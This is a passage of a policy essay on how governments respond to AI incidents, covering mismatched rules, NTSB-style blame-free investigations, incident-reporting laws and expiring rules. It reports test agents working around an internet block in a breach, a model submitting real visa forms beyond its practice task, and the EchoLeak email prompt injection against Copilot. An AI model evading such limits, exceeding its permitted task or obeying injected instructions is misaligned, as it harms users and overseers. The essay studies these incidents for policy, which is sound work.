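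Some rules cause new harm. Airport delays pushed some travellers onto more dangerous roads, and the 1962 law kept useful drugs from patients. Zeckhauser and Sunstein add the reaction to the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. They say the accident ended construction of new nuclear plants in the United States for 30 years. Pollution from the coal and oil plants built instead, they say, surely did more damage than the radiation, which a presidential commission expected to cause less than one case of cancer. They overstate the accident's effect on construction, because reactor orders had already collapsed before it, but their comparison of harms is sound.

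Finally, a rule can stay in force after the reason for it is gone. The shoe rule lasted 19 years and the export order 18 days, so missing the cause does not by itself make a rule permanent. The repair of Fable's safeguards gave officials a clear point at which to declare the problem solved, and airport security never had one.

### Does a mismatch waste the window?

A badly aimed rule can use up the one chance to pass a good one, as critics often say, but only if a better rule could have passed at the time and attention is scarce, so that passing one rule makes a second less likely.

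Experiments on climate policy support the claim about attention. *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support* (Raimi, 2021) describes one in which people became less willing to support a carbon tax after hearing about a painless alternative, a scheme that enrolled households in green electricity by default. In one version, support for the tax fell from 70% to 55%. Graduates of a public policy school, many of whom had worked in government, reacted similarly.

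Yet Raimi says that such effects are often small and avoidable. This one disappeared when the researchers told people how little the scheme would cut emissions. It also did not occur when the alternative concerned pensions rather than the climate. A mismatched rule may therefore do the most damage when the public believes that it addresses the incident's cause. It would weaken demand for a remedy less if its sponsors admitted that it was for something else.

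Legislatures can also return to a subject. In December 2004, five months after the 9/11 Commission reported, Congress created a national intelligence director and a counterterrorism centre. The airport law of 2001 had not prevented Congress from dealing with the intelligence failures later, though it took a respected inquiry and the victims' families to get it to do so.

The claim that a better rule could have passed is often weaker. In November 2001, nobody had yet worked out which intelligence reforms were needed. The FAA could ban small knives and change its instructions to crews without Congress, so those remedies did not depend on a brief political opening. In September 2026, a single senator's objection blocked a bill on safety reviews, and no rule that missed the cause had taken its place.

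Research on disasters also suggests that without a bad rule, there would often be no improvement either. *Review of Lessons of Disaster* (Reiners, 2007) reports that Birkland counts a policy change as learning only if officials deliberately use new information from a disaster to design better policy. Birkland finds such learning uncommon. For example, Congress enacted more and more measures to reduce disaster damage, but officials hardly changed their behaviour. From 1988 to mid-1996, the main federal programme for such measures received less than 2% of what the government spent on general disaster relief. A later study that Birkland cites found that each dollar spent on these measures saves four.

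*Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) compared the number and severity of floods, storms and similar events in 85 countries in 2007–2011 with changes in how those countries rated their own policies for reducing disaster risk. Countries that had suffered more did not report more improvement. But 63 of the 85 reported some improvement, so reform does not seem to depend on a disaster. Governments may overrate their own policies, and a flood rarely has a culprit in the way an AI incident does. Still, the result counts against the idea that good rules can pass only in the window after an incident.

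The loss from a wasted window can be written as

W = a × b × V × T

where a is the chance that the mismatched rule blocks a better one, b is the chance that the better rule would otherwise have passed, V is the better rule's yearly saving and T is the number of years until the next opportunity. In the invented example from the first section, the testing rule saves 18 units a year and the open-weight rule saves 8. If the next opportunity comes after three years, the testing rule could have saved 54 units by then and the open-weight rule saves 24.

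Ignoring the cost of the rules, passing the open-weight rule is the worse choice only if a × b is more than 24 ÷ 54, or about 0.44. If the two chances are equal, each has to be above two in three. With a at 50% and b at 30%, the expected loss is 8.1 units, so the mismatched rule is worth having. Critics who say a government wasted its chance therefore need evidence that a better rule had the votes and lost them because of the mismatched rule.

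## Ways to bring rules closer to causes

Independent investigations and better incident reports would help legislators learn an incident's causes before they vote, so that they could write rules that address those causes. Expiry dates would make it easier to drop a rule that turned out not to address them. Some advocates also want to draft good proposals before an incident, so that a legislature in a hurry has something suitable to pass.

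### Investigators who assign no blame

Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026) reports that experts were calling for a new federal agency to investigate AI incidents. The obvious model is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and significant accidents in other kinds of transport. Congress separated the NTSB from the Department of Transportation in 1974 because the department regulates transport and an accident may reveal faults in that regulation, according to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*.

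One recent case shows how far the NTSB looks beyond the proximate cause. On 5 January 2024, a panel that filled an unused exit blew off an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 soon after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Boeing had delivered the plane without the four bolts that should have held the panel in place. The NTSB found that Boeing had not trained, guided or supervised its workers well enough to ensure they put back the parts they removed. It also found that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had failed to make Boeing fix repeated problems of this kind, a conclusion the FAA might have been slow to reach about itself.

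The NTSB's *The Investigative Process* describes how investigators collect physical evidence, records and interviews, work out the sequence of events and determine a "probable cause". Companies can take part, which gives the NTSB access to their expertise. Investigators do not assign blame, and *Title 49* of the U.S. Code bars the use of NTSB reports in civil suits for damages. This gives people less reason to stay silent, although lawyers can still use much of the factual evidence investigators gather.

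The NTSB cannot order anyone to follow its recommendations, though the U.S. Code gives the Transportation Secretary 90 days to say whether the department will adopt a recommendation fully, partly or not at all. Recipients have still carried out 82% of the more than 13,000 recommendations that the NTSB has closed. The FAA's recent record is worse. The NTSB closed 15 recommendations to the FAA in 2025 and judged the response unacceptable in six. At the end of that year, another 197 recommendations to federal transport agencies and the Coast Guard were still open with unacceptable responses. The 82% figure is high for an agency that can only advise, but it gives easy and hard recommendations equal weight and does not measure how many accidents the recommendations prevented.

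*Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) lists inquiries into the Hugging Face breach by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission, a coalition of state attorneys general and four attorneys general acting individually. Most of these bodies can take a company to court, so OpenAI's lawyers have good reason to limit what its staff say.

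Nguyen and colleagues also object to the common description of the agents as "rogue". They argue that an inquiry focused on the models' behaviour rather than management's decisions could give the company its defence. Toh (2026), in *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, similarly wants the government to examine systemic failures to inform regulation. An investigator modelled on the NTSB could do this, as the Boeing case shows, and leave penalties to the courts and regulators.

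### What an AI investigator would need

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes three groups of causes. System factors are a developer's choices in training and building the agent. Contextual factors are the task, tools and information the agent has at the time. Cognitive errors are failures to notice something, understand it, make a good decision or carry out an action properly. The term "cognitive error" describes an agent's observable behaviour and does not assume that it thinks like a person.

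In the Hugging Face breach, training the prototype to be persistent was a system factor, and the shared software service was a contextual one. The agents' decision to keep looking for a way around the internet block would count as a cognitive error. Addressing these causes would require changes to the training, the test environment and the monitoring. The framework has no obvious place for the on-call staff who let the test continue on 27 June, so an investigator would also need something like NASA's tiers of supervision and organisation.

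To tell these causes apart, investigators need three kinds of evidence:

- activity logs, which record the agent's instructions, the information it received, its written reasoning and its actions
- system documentation and access, including a record of changes between versions and, in serious cases, the same version of the model to run again
- details of the agent's tools, such as what they let it reach, which credentials it used and what errors occurred

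Ezell and colleagues illustrate the need for logs with EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made the assistant reveal private data. Public accounts described the attack but not why it worked. Copilot may have failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from a real request, or it may have classified them as malicious and followed them anyway. These two faults need different fixes, but outsiders could not tell which had occurred.

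The record of changes matters because even a developer may not know what went wrong. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The company suspected that the problem came from a combination of changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own.

Companies also need to keep evidence long enough for investigators to use it. Ezell and colleagues report that Anthropic stored customers' exchanges for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its policies. OpenAI first noticed its agents' forbidden internet access 55 days before it linked them to the Hugging Face breach. If it had kept records of its internal tests for only 30 days, it would have deleted the earliest evidence before anyone knew it mattered.

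Storing logs for longer increases privacy risks, because logs can contain personal data. Ezell and colleagues suggest putting edited logs in incident reports, giving investigators fuller ones on request, and storing data longer only for riskier uses. They also warn that logs can be misleading, because a model's written reasoning does not always match how it reached its answer.

The main objection to this remedy is that it is slow. The NTSB aims to finish its investigations in 12 to 24 months. An AI investigation that took as long would report on the July 2026 breach between July 2027 and July 2028, when the models involved would be long out of date. But some of its findings would still apply, because any developer can let separate tests share one set of login details or leave it unclear who has the authority to stop a test.

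### Reports that record causes

Most incidents will never get a full investigation, so regulators need reports that contain some information about causes. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, studied more than 200 cases from the AI Incident Database and found six ways in which AI leads to harm:

| Intentional | Unintentional |
|---|---|
| Someone designs a system to do harm | The AI makes an error, malfunctions or is biased |
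| A user misuses a system built for other purposes | People who oversee the AI fail to catch a problem |
| An attacker interferes with an AI system | A system does harm because of the setting in which someone uses it |

Better security can reduce misuse and attacks, but it does not help when a system works as designed in an unsuitable setting. A regulator that records only the harm cannot tell which remedy to choose. The database relies on journalism, and Hoffmann warns that it overrepresents attention-grabbing cases. A government that set its priorities by counting the database's entries would again favour the most visible incidents.

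The EU, California and New York have passed laws that require reports, but mainly after harm has occurred. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

| Law | What a developer must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents, defined mainly by harm that has happened | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents, most of which involve harm; some deception by a model also counts | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
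| New York's RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents, as California defines them | 72 hours |

California officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet their threshold, according to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the breach reportable under the Act but warns that future incidents may not be. An escape involving only an unreleased prototype would be a harder case, because the Act mostly applies after release. EU law also does not require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn with one another.

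Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, tested their own reporting criteria on ten AI incidents to see whether the criteria would have triggered an alarm, when, and on what evidence. Five incidents qualified for international escalation, two for a lower-level alert, and three for neither, including an alleged plot to use the poison ricin. The exercise also showed a weakness in current laws, which assess incidents one at a time. At the peak of one episode, users of the Grok chatbot produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexual images an hour. A single image might fall below a legal threshold even though the total harm was severe.

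EU rules already require banks to combine computer failures with the same root cause. For continuing harms, such as the psychological effects of chatbots, Gomez and colleagues suggest going further by having regulators track the usual rate of harm and act when the rate rises abnormally. This would suit the chatbot cases better than SB 243's count of crisis referrals, as long as companies measured the harm the same way.

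GovAI wants reporting laws to cover near misses and incidents in training, testing and internal use. It also wants developers to preserve specified data, submit to independent investigation after serious incidents and make plans to fix the failures. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a near miss that such laws could cover. An Anthropic model was meant to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way between May and August. The department processed none of them, but the same behaviour on a bank's website could have been costly.

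After Anthropic disclosed this in October, the White House task force said developers must report incidents immediately, and it put a defence official in charge of designing a reporting process. Federal agencies also published voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents. The reporting process will be more useful if its forms cover what the model could reach and who knew about the problem, as well as what damage the model did.

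A reporting system can struggle to serve both learning and punishment, because companies will not volunteer their mistakes to an agency that may fine them. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed nine safety-critical industries and found that few systems try to do both. They suggest separate systems, such as a confidential one for learning and another that lets the public prompt an audit. GovAI proposes trying out legal protection for developers that report early and candidly. Such protection could let a careless company escape a penalty by reporting quickly, so it should not cover a company that ignores the same warning twice.

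Reports also help only if someone acts on them. On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. NTSB researchers later found evidence of close encounters between planes and helicopters in safety reports and flight data from before the collision.

### Rules that expire

Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, drew on her study of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act to develop an influential argument against lasting rules passed in a crisis. Congress passed the act, which regulates company accounts, after frauds at the energy company Enron and the telecommunications company WorldCom. President Bush signed it on 30 July 2002, five weeks after WorldCom disclosed its fraud.

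*The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (Romano, 2005) examined four of the Act's provisions. They required fully independent audit committees, stopped auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit, banned most company loans to executives, and made chief executives certify the accounts. Romano found little support for them in the research that existed in 2002, and argued that reformers had been promoting such ideas well before the scandals that led to the Act. In 2012, Romano proposed that financial laws passed in a crisis should come up for mandatory review or expire after several years, so that legislators could reconsider them with better information and less pressure.

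John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, replied that a crisis is often the only time reform can pass. Investors are numerous and scattered, while banks and large companies lobby all year round. An expiry date would delay the decision until the public has stopped watching, and the industry could win just by blocking renewal. The same imbalance exists in AI, where a few rich companies face millions of users.

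Later research also suggests that a review may be inconclusive. In 2014, John Coates and Suraj Srinivasan reviewed more than 120 papers on Sarbanes-Oxley. They found that its costs had fallen over time and that financial reporting appeared to have improved, but they could not determine whether the benefits exceeded the costs. Congress also corrected part of the law without an expiry date to prompt it, when in 2010 it permanently exempted smaller companies from an expensive outside audit of their financial controls.

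The Patriot Act, which expanded government surveillance 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, is a good test of expiry clauses. Sixteen of its provisions were due to expire at the end of 2005. After a short extension, Congress made 14 of them permanent in March 2006 and set new expiry dates for the other two, then extended those dates several times.

One of those two provisions, section 215, let the government demand business records. In 2013, the former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden revealed that the government was using it to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. The next year, an official oversight board reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. In 2015, Congress let section 215 lapse for a day, then restored it without allowing the government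 to collect records in bulk. It lapsed again in March 2020, and Congress has not renewed it.

The expiry date in 2015 forced a vote, but Snowden's disclosures and the board's report gave legislators a reason to change the law. In 2006, legislators had much less information about how the government used its powers, and they kept nearly all of those powers. An expiry clause therefore works better if the same law orders an independent study that will be ready before the vote.

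### Proposals drafted in advance

Holly Elmore, the founder of the advocacy group PauseAI US, argues that AI incidents do not produce good policy by themselves. Elmore says an incident works as a warning only if people already know what such an event would mean, recognise it quickly and can see what to do next. Elmore imagines an AI system that kills several thousand intensive-care patients. One hospital blames a power cut and another a bad software update. By the time investigators find the real cause, much of the public has moved on. Elmore concludes that advocates should educate people beforehand rather than wait for a disaster.

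This is consistent with Kingdon's account of policy windows, and the Montreal Protocol is a good example of groundwork that succeeded. But groundwork also leads people to see what they expect. Elmore wants the public to read many kinds of AI harm, from misuse to loss of control, as a sign that development should pause. People who have learned this will reach the same conclusion whatever caused the incident. Elmore could answer that a pause is valuable because nobody has to understand the cause first. That is a reasonable argument for stopping the activity that did the harm while investigators work, but a weaker one for a general halt, which needs evidence about AI as a whole.

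Drafters can reduce the risk of a poor fit by writing several proposals for different causes. If the next incident were equally likely to involve each of Hoffmann's six mechanisms, a proposal for one mechanism would have a one-in-six chance of fitting. Writing three proposals, each for a different mechanism, would raise the chance that one fits to one in two. Drafters should also state in each proposal what kind of incident it does not suit, though its sponsors will be tempted to leave that out.

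Legislators could also test a draft against past incidents, as Gomez and colleagues tested their reporting criteria. For example, a bill on testing before public release would not cover the Hugging Face breach, because it leaves out internal use. Its sponsors could then extend the bill to internal use or stop presenting it as a response to the breach. This check takes a few days, but a draft that covers every past incident may still not cover the next one.

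### Acting in two stages

Public attention rarely lasts as long as an investigation like the 9/11 Commission's. One response is to start with narrow, temporary measures and decide on lasting rules once the findings are in.

The NTSB did something similar after the 2025 collision near Washington. It issued two urgent recommendations on 7 March, 37 days after the crash, because it had already established that helicopters on one route could fly too close to planes using a particular runway. The Transportation Secretary acted on them immediately. The NTSB kept investigating the full cause of the crash, held a three-day hearing, and finished in early 2026.

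After the Hugging Face breach, a government with the necessary powers could have issued a temporary order, in force until investigators reported, requiring developers to cut hacking tests off from any system with a route to the internet and to preserve their logs. It could then have made lasting rules on monitoring, staff authority and outside audits. The temporary order would have slowed some useful tests, but it would have addressed the known danger without assuming that anyone understood the rest of what went wrong.

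If an investigation takes up to 24 months and a legislature needs six more to act on it, a one-year temporary rule can expire well before its replacement is ready. But a rule that stays in force until legislators replace it gives them little reason to return to the subject.

The invented example from the first section shows the trade-off. Suppose that a legislature can immediately pass the open-weight rule, which saves 8 units of harm a year. After an investigation, it has a chance q of replacing that rule with the testing rule, which saves 18. If it makes the first rule permanent, it never returns to the subject. Leaving aside what the rules cost, the expected yearly saving after the investigation is:

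| Choice | Formula | If q is 30% | If q is 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent first rule | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| First rule expires | 18q | 5.4 | 10.8 |
| First rule stays until replaced | 18q + 8(1 − q) | 11 | 14 |

The expiring rule beats the permanent one only if q, the chance that a better rule passes, is above 44%. Keeping the first rule until a better one passes is best unless removing the deadline makes a better rule much less likely. If q is 60% with a deadline, expiry is better only when q would be below 28% without one. But if the first rule also costs 10 units a year, it does more harm than good, and automatic expiry is safer. A cheap, narrow measure can therefore stay in place pending review, while an expensive one should end unless legislators vote to keep it.

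The approach can fail at either stage. The first measure may miss the cause, as the June export order did, and officials may keep renewing a temporary measure for fear of blame. The second stage may never come, because a legislature can decline to act on the investigators' findings. A law could require ministers or agencies to respond publicly to each finding within 90 days, as the Transportation Secretary must respond to the NTSB. That would make a refusal visible, but a better rule would still need enough votes to pass.
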